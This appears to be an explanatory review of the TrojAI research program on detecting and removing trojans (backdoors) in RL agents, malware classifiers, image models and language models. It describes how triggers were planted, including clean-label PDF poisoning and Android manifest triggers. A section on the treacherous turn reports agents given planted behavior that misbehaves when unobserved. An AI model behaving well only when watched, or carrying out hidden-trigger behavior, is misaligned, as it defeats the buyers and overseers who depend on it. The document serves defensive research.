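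Randomized LavaWorld, from August 2023, places ten lava squares at random on an 11-by-11 grid. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, and a trojaned agent that observes the cross walks into one of them. A random layout contains a cross roughly one to six times in 10,000, depending on whether the grid's outer squares are walls, so a buyer who tested the agent for a few hundred episodes would probably never see a cross.

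Colorful Memory, from September 2024, requires the agent to remember an object. The agent starts in a room with either a key or a ball, then goes down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for choosing the object that matches the one in the room, which it can no longer see. Each wall square has one of six colors, and the trigger is a particular pattern of colors. A trojaned agent that has passed the trigger chooses the wrong object. Because the agent has to remember both the object and the trigger, the evaluators used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

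Some of these triggers covered nine squares at the end of the corridor, some covered three squares in the starting room, and some combined the two. Nine squares have 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible patterns, so the right one would almost never appear by chance, but three squares have only 216. A buyer who ran 1,000 test episodes on an agent with a three-square trigger could expect four or five wrong choices, although they might look like ordinary errors.

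The trojaned agents also tended to misbehave when the walls only resembled the trigger. To reduce this, the evaluators added training worlds whose walls differed from the trigger in just a few squares and rewarded the agents for making the normal choice in them. They had used a similar technique on image classifiers.

The October 2024 round used a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a physics simulator. A three-wheeled car has to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while teal cubes wander around it. Simulated lidar measures the direction and distance of objects around the car. The trigger is two cubes that hold fixed positions relative to the car, for example by flanking or tailing it. When they do, a trojaned car drives to the red circle. Reese and colleagues compare this to bystanders waiting to activate hidden behavior in an autonomous machine.

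An adversary with two vehicles could plausibly produce this trigger on a real road. But Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger may not count as in-distribution. Wandering cubes can be on both sides of the car at one moment, but they would almost certainly never follow it in formation for a whole episode. A system with memory or a person watching the car could notice this, but the networks in their experiments processed only one moment at a time.

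### How often the trojans took hold

Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how many training runs produced an agent with a success rate of at least 95 percent. For the trojaned agents below, success means carrying out the attacker's behavior when the trigger is present.

| Environment | Clean agents that learned the task | Trojaned agents that learned the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
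| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

They conclude that in-distribution triggers can take more effort to plant. The cross of lava squares supports this, but the flanking cubes do not, since that trojan was planted successfully almost every time. A low success rate is also a small obstacle for an attacker, who can discard the failures and deliver an agent that works. At a 13 percent success rate, that takes seven or eight attempts on average, and these agents take little compute to train.

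The experiments do not show whether such a trojan would still work when moved from a simulator to a real machine, where sensors are noisy and objects do not hold exact positions. Ashcraft and colleagues describe their environments as "distinctly toy problems" and suggest this question for future work.

### The treacherous turn

The evaluators also tested whether an agent would learn to conceal bad behavior without anyone planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues a different goal once they cannot. In his example, a machine built to make paperclips cooperates with its operators until it can stop them from switching it off, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

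The evaluators represented the observer by a signal or a second agent in a simple environment, and set the rewards to favor a treacherous turn. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training never produced one. But the evaluators easily planted similar behavior by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples. The planted behavior is an ordinary trojan triggered by a sign that the agent is not being observed.

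The failure to produce a natural treacherous turn is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the agents were small, the environments were simple, and the published account is short and omits the number of training runs. The planted behavior is more relevant to a buyer, because it shows that a supplier could deliver an agent that behaves well whenever it detects an observer.

The team also briefly tried groups of agents, and planted a trojan in one member by retraining it with an altered reward. Reese and colleagues suggest that trojans could be much harder to identify in groups, especially if the agents divided the malicious behavior among themselves. The program gave priority to other work.

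### A trojan in a PDF scanner

Producing a trigger is often easier in cybersecurity because the attacker writes the malicious file and can put the trigger in it. But the file still has to work. Unlike a photograph, which remains valid after a few pixels change, a program may stop running if a few of its bytes are changed at random.

The first cybersecurity round opened on December 16, 2022 (Majurski, 2022, *cyber-pdf-dec2022 is Live on the Leaderboard*). Its models classified PDF documents as harmless or malicious. The evaluators trained them on 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio. A program called Mimicus converted each file into 135 numbers, such as its page count and the number of JavaScript objects in it, and each model, a network of two to seven layers, classified the file from these numbers.

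The evaluators planted each trojan in four steps:

1. They trained a clean model and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output, to find the most influential features.
2. They chose between 3 and 30 of these features as the trigger and gave each a fixed value, either the most common or the least common one in the dataset.
3. They put these values into some of the harmless files' data and left the label "harmless" in place.
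4. They discarded any altered example that Mimicus could not map back to a valid PDF, and trained a new model on the rest along with the normal data.

If the trigger includes a page count of 37 and exactly four JavaScript objects, the model learns from the altered examples that files with these values are harmless. The attacker then builds a malicious PDF with the same values, and the model classifies it as harmless. This is a clean-label attack, so the attacker needs no control over the labels. A security company that collects files from the internet would correctly label the altered ones harmless and train the trojan into its own product.

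The validity check in the fourth step makes the attack more realistic but does not prove it would work in practice. The check covered the harmless files used in training, whereas the attacker has to give a malicious file the same values without disabling the malware. If the trigger requires a file with no JavaScript and the malware runs on JavaScript, the attacker cannot use that trigger.

### Android apps, botnet traffic and packed programs

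The Android round of November 2023 used data on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012. The original dataset had about 525,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contacts a certain address. A small network trained on fewer features was 99 percent accurate, though a classifier that called every app harmless would be right 96 percent of the time.

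The evaluators limited the trigger to permissions and hardware components in the app's manifest, a file that lists what the app needs from the phone. An attacker can easily add entries to this file, and an app that requests access to a camera it never uses should still run as before. This makes the Android trigger more convincing than the PDF one.

While preparing the round, the evaluators tried existing detectors, the best of which had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against an attack called Combined Greedy. The contracted teams did better than one might expect from these figures. About 90 percent of judgments were correct across the detectors that Reese and colleagues selected for later analysis.

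A trigger made of influential features can also fool a clean model. The figures for the Android round appear to include clean models that missed at least 87 percent of the malware containing a trigger. An attacker who knew which features such a model relied on could evade it without a trojan.

The two botnet rounds, in February and March 2024, used models that look for command-and-control traffic, the messages an attacker uses to direct infected computers. Each model took the first 784 bytes of a network session and arranged them as a 28-by-28 grayscale image, one byte per pixel, which let the evaluators use standard image networks. The data included traffic from real botnets and harmless traffic from programs such as Gmail and Skype.

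A trigger could change only bytes in a packet's payload, which carries the message. The headers, which carry addresses and other delivery information, had to stay intact or the packet might not arrive. A botnet's operator writes the software at both ends of the connection, so they could plausibly put chosen bytes in the payload. For the March round, the evaluators randomized the addresses in the headers because a model could otherwise learn to recognize particular machines rather than malicious traffic.

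The August 2024 round dealt with packers, programs that compress or scramble other programs and that malware authors use to hide code from scanners. The models took the raw bytes of a malicious Windows program as input and identified the packer that had produced it. The trigger was a section of arbitrary bytes added to the file, which made a trojaned model more likely to classify the packer as UPX, a common one. An analyst who believed this result would presumably start with the wrong unpacking tool.

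Reese and colleagues list a sixth cybersecurity round, cyber-git-dec2024, with 180 very small models, but their account of the cybersecurity triggers leaves it out.

### Scores on agents and on malware classifiers

The evaluators again selected the better detectors from each round for analysis. The table shows these detectors' average scores in five rounds. No detector in the packer round met the usual standard, and neither did the botnet detectors, so the evaluators lowered it for both rounds.

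| Round | Selected detectors | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 19 from 5 teams | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 17 from 5 teams | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 8 from 4 teams | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Botnet traffic, March 2024 | 3 from 1 team | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Packers, August 2024 | 5 from 2 teams | 0.72 | 0.67 |

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for linear weight analysis on the original LavaWorld. At least one other team matched that score. The trigger's unnaturally large numbers may have left an obvious trace in such small networks. On Randomized LavaWorld, the linear method's ROC-AUC fell to 0.89, and its cross-entropy of 0.69 was no better than guessing. The best competing detector still had a ROC-AUC of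 1.00.

The best detectors could therefore find trojans even when the trigger occurred naturally. But every trojaned model in Randomized LavaWorld had the same trigger, the cross, and the same response to it, although the program had originally planned to vary the triggers. A detector trained on this round's labeled models could have learned to recognize a response to a cross in the weights, which would not help against an adversary who chose a different shape.

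The evaluators tried to limit this kind of learning. Majurski (2023) told teams in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that they would start with one example model and receive more once scores stopped improving. The training set eventually grew to 222 models. In other tests, Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 models.

The packer results were much weaker than a ROC-AUC of 0.72 might suggest. Reese and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the selected detectors flagged 83 percent of the trojaned models but also 72 percent of the clean ones.

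The strength of the trojans may help explain the gap between the two families. The trojaned agents reversed their behavior almost every time the trigger appeared, while the packer trigger only made a wrong answer more likely. How the evaluators planted the trojans may also matter. In the agent rounds they rewarded the opposite of the normal behavior, which probably changes a network more than a clean-label attack does. The rounds differed in too many other ways to confirm either explanation.

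### Whether small models are easier to inspect

Based on the idea that a trojan can hide in a large network's spare capacity, Huster and colleagues suggest that developers avoid making a model much larger than its task requires.

If the spare-capacity argument were right, detectors should have done worse on larger models. The agents and malware classifiers were a useful test of this because many of them were tiny. Size had no consistent effect, and in two cases detectors did better on the larger models. In the Android round, they correctly judged 87 percent of models with fewer than five layers and 95 percent of deeper ones. In Colorful Memory, they correctly judged 82 percent of the smaller networks and 92 percent of the larger ones.

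In Safety Gymnasium, detectors correctly classified 95 percent of the networks with two hidden layers and 84 percent of those with three, so the extra layer made detection harder. But they correctly classified 94 percent of wide networks and 85 percent of narrow ones, even though the wide ones had about twice as many connections between layers.

Comparing rounds shows no clearer pattern. The packer models averaged about 3.4 megabytes and the image classifiers of September 2022 averaged 145 megabytes, yet the best detector in that image round scored 0.99. A smaller model would save a buyer money and might help some detectors, but the buyer could not count on the trojan being easier to find.

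The size and visibility of the trigger also had less effect than one might expect. In the Android and packer rounds, the number of features or bytes in the trigger made almost no difference to detection. In Colorful Memory, detectors correctly classified 77 percent of the models with no trigger at the end of the corridor and 92 percent of the others. The first group apparently consists of models with the three-square trigger and their clean counterparts. If so, the trojans hardest to find in the weights were the ones a buyer was most likely to set off by accident, so running a few thousand test episodes would have usefully supplemented the detectors.

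### What the tasks suggest about intended uses

Judging by the tasks chosen, the sponsors may have had at least two uses in mind beyond analyzing images and text. One is protecting government networks. Reese and colleagues describe cybersecurity as an area of special interest, and their executive summary illustrates the threat with an intrusion detection system that lets an attacker's traffic through when it contains a hidden trigger. Commercial malware scanners also fit the program's focus on finished models, since agencies typically buy them ready-made. The packer round suggests a second, more specialized use, which is helping analysts who take malware apart.

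The other likely use is autonomous vehicles. Reese and colleagues compare the Safety Gymnasium car to a self-driving car, a walking robot and an uncrewed vessel in a harbor, and Ashcraft and colleagues mention a drone that flies into an area from which it cannot recover. An opponent's vehicles could also flank or tail a patrol boat or drone without breaking into its systems.

The evaluators also made some choices for convenience. They used grid worlds because these were easy to modify, and they took the malware data from existing research collections, including Android apps that were more than ten years old by the time of the round. A classifier trained on those apps would be of little use to an agency defending current phones.

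## From detecting trojans to removing them, 2022 to 2024

A detector can only indicate that a model probably contains a trojan. The buyer must then decide whether to discard a model that may have taken a lot of money and computing time to build. Reese and colleagues call discarding a model "often impractical and undesirable". When IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, it therefore asked the teams to disable trojans while preserving as much of a model's normal accuracy as possible.

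If a repair method does little harm to clean models, a buyer can use it on every model it receives without knowing which ones have trojans. That would help with trojans that detectors miss, including some that, in theory, no detector can find.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave a mathematical argument that backdoors can be made undetectable. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and later sells applicants instructions for altering a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

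In their definition, the attacker has two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier, which rules out trying every possible key.

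One of their constructions works on any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one, but otherwise behaves like the original. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers will never find an input on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Trigger inversion would also fail, since no single trigger, such as a yellow square, works on every input.

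TrojAI's detectors had access to the weights, so they might have found the signature check inside the network. Another construction hides the trojan even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Telling the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. But the proof covers only two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and most of the program's rounds used deep networks.

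The result is compatible with the program's high detection scores because it rules out only a detector that works against every attacker. The evaluators usually planted trojans by poisoning data, a method that Goldwasser and colleagues expected to leave detectable traces.

### The argument for removal without detection

Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that mitigation could be practical and could avoid some of the difficulties of detection. The paper does call for ways to neutralize backdoors without finding them, but its own results on the three it considers are mixed:

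- The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm with honest random numbers. This suits a buyer who is only renting computing power. It is much harder to arrange when the buyer also relies on the supplier's expertise.
- The buyer could retrain the delivered model for a few steps. The paper shows that backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
- The buyer could add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. This works if the buyer knows how much a trigger can change an input. An attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it, and enough noise to stop that trigger might make the model useless.

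The finding about retraining is awkward for TrojAI, because several of its main repair methods retrain the model.

Two of the same researchers and new coauthors later provided stronger support by proving that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones.

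Suppose a buyer knows that the right answer is always some fixed multiple of the input, but not which multiple. The buyer wants the answer for 7 and fears that 7 is a trigger. It picks a random number, say 12, and runs the model on 12 and on 19, which is 12 + 7. If the model returns 36 and 57, the answer for 7 is 57 − 36, or 21. The model never receives the 7, so a trojan that responds to 7 stays inactive.

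The method depends on a known pattern in the correct answers, and street signs have no obvious equivalent. This paper fits Reese and colleagues' description better than the one they cite, but it appeared in November 2024, after both of the program's mitigation rounds had begun, so it cannot have been the reason for adding them.

### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs and correcting the model

One of the three approaches the teams tried was sample rejection, which checks each input while the model is in use and does not classify suspicious ones. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter clean inputs in many ways and record how the model's outputs change. They reject a new input if altering it changes the outputs differently. Boston University tested inputs using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the model's confidence hardly changed over five such runs, the team treated the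 input as probably containing a trigger.

Input purification alters every input to try to destroy any trigger in it. Boston University blurred the pictures, because many triggers consist of sharp edges and fine detail. Blurring would presumably not destroy a filter that tints the whole picture, or triggers hidden in the broad, gradual variations of an image, as in an attack that Reese and colleagues describe in their literature review.

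Both approaches leave the trojan in the weights, so it still endangers anyone who runs the model without the filter. Model correction changes the weights themselves. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which the obvious method, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, was largely ineffective and barely changed the size of the weights. A trojaned model already labels clean pictures correctly, so training on more of them does little to change it.

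Distillation avoids this problem by training a new, smaller model to imitate the original. If the training inputs contain no trigger, the new model has little chance to learn the trojan. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, called distillation "a pretty reliable mitigation" in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Reese and colleagues single out two other methods as promising, both of which keep the original network but force its weights to change.

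### Selective Amnesia

The Peraton and Indiana University team developed Selective Amnesia, or SEAM. It exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities when it learns something new. The method has three steps:

1. Take a small set of clean inputs and give them random labels.
2. Retrain the model on these inputs, so that it forgets both its main task and the trojan.
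3. Retrain it on a small set of clean inputs with correct labels. The main task returns, but the trojan does not, because none of the examples contains the trigger.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether the model has one. On three standard image datasets, *Selective Amnesia* (2022) reports good results using 0.1 percent of the training data for forgetting and 10 percent for recovery. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, that means 50 pictures for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery. On TrojAI models, a recovery set of 0.1 percent was enough to suppress the trojans completely.

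A buyer without clean data cannot use the method. Taking the recovery data from the supplier would also be risky, since a hostile supplier could include the trigger and plant the trojan again.

### ETF-FT

The University of California San Diego team based its method on neural collapse, a pattern that appears in the last layer of large, thoroughly trained classifiers. One can picture each class's row of weights in that layer as an arrow. In neural collapse, the arrows have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two arrows is:

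cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

Three classes give a cosine of −0.5, or an angle of 120 degrees. Five give −0.25, or about 104 degrees.

The team found that trojans disturb this symmetry, perhaps because the target class includes pictures with the trigger as well as its own. ETF-FT overwrites the last layer with a randomly generated ETF, freezes it, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on a small clean dataset. This trains the earlier layers to match each class to its new arrow, but doesn't train them to match the trigger to the attacker's class.

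An attacker who knew about ETF-FT could train the trojaned model with an ETF as its last layer from the start. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) tests this:

| | Accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.68 | 90.65 |
| After repair with 5% clean data | 91.48 | 2.56 |
| After repair with 1% clean data | 89.91 | 4.61 |

The repair removed nearly all of the trojan's effect and also improved accuracy. But with 1 percent clean data, the attack success rate varied by about 4 points between runs. The researchers chose the countermeasure themselves, and an attacker might find a better one.

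ETF-FT does not transfer directly to large language models, because K arrows in this arrangement need at least K − 1 dimensions. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the program's last mitigation round, has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its last layer.

### The fidelity score

A mitigation method can fail by leaving the trojan active or by ruining the model. The program combined the two in one score, fidelity:

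fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. It has removed 80 percent of the attack's success (0.76/0.95) and kept 90 percent of the accuracy (0.81/0.90), so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

A repair that removed 90 percent of the attack's success and kept 80 percent of the accuracy would also score 0.72, though a buyer worried about sabotage would surely prefer it. Reese and colleagues therefore let users decide how to trade off removing the attack against keeping accuracy. The score can exceed 1 when a repair improves accuracy. The ETF-FT repair with 5 percent clean data works out at 1.01.

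Clean models have no attack to remove, so the program treated removal as complete and scored them only on how much accuracy they kept. A method that does nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every trojaned one. If half the models are clean, it averages 0.5, which could easily be mistaken for partial success.

### The image round of June 2024

In both mitigation rounds, the teams' software received models with no indication of which had trojans. The evaluators then tested the repaired models on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. The program had a weight-only track and a freestyle track, in which teams could also add filters that ran alongside the model.

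Reese and colleagues give results from the image round for SRI's method, Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), and a simple comparison method that prunes weights. PSMA is a separate neural network that examines the classifier's internal activity on a new picture and on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and the other changes the internal activity so that the classifier gives the right answer.

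| Method | ASR after | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in their text, still by far the best of the three. Pruning cut the attack success rate to 0.24 but damaged clean models so much that it scored about the same as doing nothing would on an evenly mixed set.

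SRI trained PSMA on 288 street sign classifiers from the September 2022 detection round, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 triggered pictures for each model. A buyer would not have this training data. NIST also lists 288 models in the June 2024 training set, so the two sets may be the same. The high score shows that PSMA can correct trojans similar to those it was trained on. In a separate test on the 2022 models, replacing the reference pictures with ones from outside the models' domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 0.18 to 0.29.

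### The language model round of October 2024

In the language model round, the teams received only two training models. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the hidden test set had 21 models. They were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's smaller gemma-2-2b-it that the evaluators had trained on 20,000 prompts. The evaluators aimed for attack success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, so some of the trojans were unreliable from the start. Each team's software had an hour per model and no access to the test prompts.

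Fidelity used the score on the MMLU knowledge test in place of accuracy. The leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce has seven entries:

| Fidelity | ASR after (trojaned models) | MMLU after (all models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 0.663 | 0.578 |
| 0.507 | 0.586 | 0.523 |
| 0.455 | 0.761 | 0.591 |
| 0.447 | 0.773 | 0.589 |
| 0.418 | 0.755 | 0.554 |
| 0.298 | 0.405 | 0.251 |
| 0.224 | 0.583 | 0.234 |

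The best score, 0.52, was only 0.09 higher than a method that changed nothing would have scored. The leaderboard gives separate MMLU averages for trojaned models, clean models and all models, and these are consistent only if 12 of the 21 models had trojans. A method that left every model unchanged would therefore have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

The third entry, which has the same name as NIST's sample code, comes close to this case. Its remaining attack success rate of 0.76 is almost the average of the three planted levels, so it can have weakened the trojans very little, yet it ranked above four other entries. The fifth entry came from the team that developed Selective Amnesia and scored slightly below what an entry would get for doing nothing. The leaderboard doesn't list methods, so the team may have used a different one.

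The best repair still left the triggers working about two-thirds of the time. Its MMLU scores suggest that it kept around 98 percent of the clean models' ability. If so, its average fidelity on the trojaned models alone was only about 0.18.

In the entry with the lowest remaining attack success rate, the trojan still worked 40.5% of the time. The repair had also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 0.25, no better than guessing.

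Language models may be harder to repair than image classifiers, but these two rounds can't establish that, because PSMA had hundreds of labeled models to learn from and the language model teams had only two. SRI designed a method for this situation, Tele-LoRA, which examines a language model's activity on harmless sentences and predicts a small set of weight changes that should suppress a trojan. The experiments Reese and colleagues describe tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Reese and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are a different problem, since the same ones often work on many models, whereas each trojan is specific to its model.

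Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved scientific problem. The program's methods can reduce the threat, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A buyer also cannot calculate fidelity for its own model, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. After a repair, the buyer can measure the loss in accuracy but not how much of the trojan is left.

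## The search for trojans in public models, and clean models that look trojaned

The evaluators planted every trojan in the program's rounds, so the rounds measured how well detectors and repairs worked but did not measure how often anyone plants a trojan outside a laboratory. In a chapter on threats, Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's detection methods, tried on models from public repositories, had not identified "coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems", and that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild".

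### How much the repository search can show

The threat chapter gives this result in one sentence and omits the number of models scanned, the detectors used and the number of models flagged. It refers to a later description, but the evaluators' sections on natural trojans, where one might expect it, cover other experiments.

The missing figures matter because a search that finds no trojans only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a perfect detector finds none among n randomly chosen models, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 3 percent for a scan of 100 models and 0.03 percent for a scan of 10,000. On a site with a million models, 0.03 percent could still mean up to 300 trojaned models. If the detector misses half of all trojans, these limits double.

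The program's detectors were also not ideal for this job. Many of them learned from labeled reference models, which don't come with a model uploaded by a stranger, and a detector built for one type of AI often failed on another. Reese and colleagues describe one successful method for judging a single model. It trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect one, then tests for statistical differences between the original and its students, which appear when the original has a trojan.

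The result is also worded narrowly. The search could have found one trojan in a model that few people download without contradicting the stated result, because that would not be a coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. The result is still evidence against the idea that popular public models are full of trojans, since even mediocre detectors should have found a cluster of similar ones.

### Why most alarms would be false

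Scanning a repository is harder than scoring well in a TrojAI round, because trojans are presumably far rarer there. The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends on the share of models with trojans (s), the share of those that the detector catches (d) and the share of clean models that it wrongly flags (f):

share of alarms that are right = s · d / (s · d + (1 − s) · f)

A hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. When half the models have trojans, as in most of the program's rounds, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct. When one model in 10,000 has a trojan, about 0.2 percent are correct. In a repository of a million models at that rate, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 trojaned models and also flag 49,995 clean ones. An analyst who spent an hour on each alarm would need about 25 working years to check them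 all.

If trojans are that rare, half the detector's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than one in 11,000 clean models. The program could not have confirmed that any detector was this accurate, because that would require testing about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. The evaluators built fewer than 10,000 clean models in all, and their largest hidden test set had 252.

Scanners for ordinary malware in model files also raise false alarms. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 12,973 model files from Hugging Face with a tracer that flags suspicious system commands. The tracer flagged 86 files, of which 14 were malicious and 72 were false alarms. A researcher can settle such cases by reading the code. A flagged trojan is harder to confirm, because a trigger that a detector reconstructs may work even though nobody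 planted it.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A natural trojan is a weakness in a clean model that behaves like a trojan. It usually comes from a shortcut in the training data. Reese and colleagues mention a model that has seen cows only on grass and learns to associate cows with grass. The evaluators came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that someone intended the behavior.

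Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion may find a working trigger even when no attacker put it there. The program counted these alarms as errors.

A buyer might view natural trojans differently from the program, since an attacker can use them too. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the supplier, only a way to discover the weakness, such as experimenting on a copy of the model. Removing a hostile supplier from the supply chain would therefore not prevent the attack. A detector that flags the weakness is useful to the buyer, even if the program's scoring penalized it.

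These weaknesses may be common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for natural counterparts to 20 known types of planted backdoor in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet. They found 315, an average of about 5.6 per model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. Several of the researchers belonged to Purdue's TrojAI team.

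This result suggests that a broad scan of public models with a sensitive scanner would raise alarms on many clean models, and someone would then have to decide which weaknesses were deliberate. A less sensitive scanner would raise fewer alarms but leave most natural weaknesses in place for an attacker to find.

### Clean models that fooled several teams

Johns Hopkins APL searched the program's own clean models for possible natural trojans. It took each team's best detector from each of the first 12 rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams misjudged. There were 126 among 1,730 clean test models, or 7 percent. The share ranged from 1 percent in September 2022 to 14 percent in June 2020 and March 2021.

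APL then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each setting the evaluators had used to build the models, such as the number of classes, it compared them with 10,000 random groups of the same size. A setting counted as significant if the misjudged models were more unusual on it than 95 percent of the random groups.

In the February 2021 image round, the strength of adversarial training was the only training setting that passed the 95 percent threshold. The misjudged clean models tended to have the strongest adversarial training, even though the evaluators had used it partly to make false alarms rarer. This result alone could be luck, since about one setting in 20 passes the threshold by chance. But the same pattern appeared a month later in the sentiment classifiers, a different kind of model.

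In that March 2021 round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on Amazon reviews of groceries, one of 11 datasets in use. Models trained on one or two particular datasets also made up a large share of the misjudged ones in April 2021 and January 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that some datasets may produce more natural weaknesses, or that the detectors may have had trouble with models trained on data unlike the rest. The researchers had not confirmed that any of the 126 models contained a natural trojan.

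Either explanation would make adding a second detector less useful for reducing false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flag 5 percent of clean models, and a model is considered suspicious only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25 percent. In the repository of a million models, the pair would catch 81 of the 100 trojans and flag about 2,500 clean models, so about 3 percent of the flagged models would contain trojans, compared with 0.2 percent for one detector. If both detectors tend to flag the same clean models, the improvement is smaller.

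### Crafting triggers for clean image models

The evaluators also tested directly whether a clean model could have a trigger that worked as well as a planted one. They searched for patches that made each of the September 2022 traffic sign classifiers misread signs. This is an ordinary adversarial attack, but they restricted it to patches that could pass for the program's triggers. They had to work around their own image generator because its simulated rain and fog provided no gradient for the search.

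The evaluators tried three sizes of patch in two positions. Patches in the top right corner of the background were 48, 32 or 16 pixels across, in a picture 256 pixels wide. Patches on the sign covered 50 to 75 percent, 35 to 50 percent, or 5 to 15 percent of it. The smallest patches on the sign closely matched the planted polygons. They attacked each model five times from different random starting points, each time with a randomly chosen class of sign to misread.

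Large background patches worked on nearly every model, clean or trojaned, because they were big enough for the model to treat them as the main sign. Small background patches usually succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, although a few succeeded much more often. On average, small patches worked better on the sign than in the background.

Clean and trojaned models gave similar results, except that some small patches on trojaned models succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Many of these patches matched the planted trojan. When the evaluators started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73 percent of the successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. When they started from a class without one, 18 percent produced a label that a planted trigger also produced. Most of the patches that matched a trojan also looked like the original polygons.

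The evaluators then tested whether any patch would work by replacing the optimized patches with solid black ones, random noise, or a traffic sign from outside the model's classes. Black and noise patches had no effect in the background at any size. On the sign itself, black patches worked better than noise or the out-of-class sign, but the optimized patches always worked best. Triggering this kind of weakness therefore usually requires a specific pattern, as triggering a planted trojan does.

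Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are real but milder than planted ones. They report that no natural patch with the size and position of a planted trigger worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. They add that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the program's scores.

The experiment gives little support to that last point, because the evaluators were looking for the cause of false positives in a round that had produced very few. Only one of the 108 clean models in the September 2022 round was misjudged by at least half the teams. Yet the same report lists among its lessons learned that natural weaknesses often led to false positives. Scoring each clean model for natural weaknesses and checking whether detectors flag the high scorers more often could reconcile the two statements. Reese and colleagues leave that experiment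 to future work.

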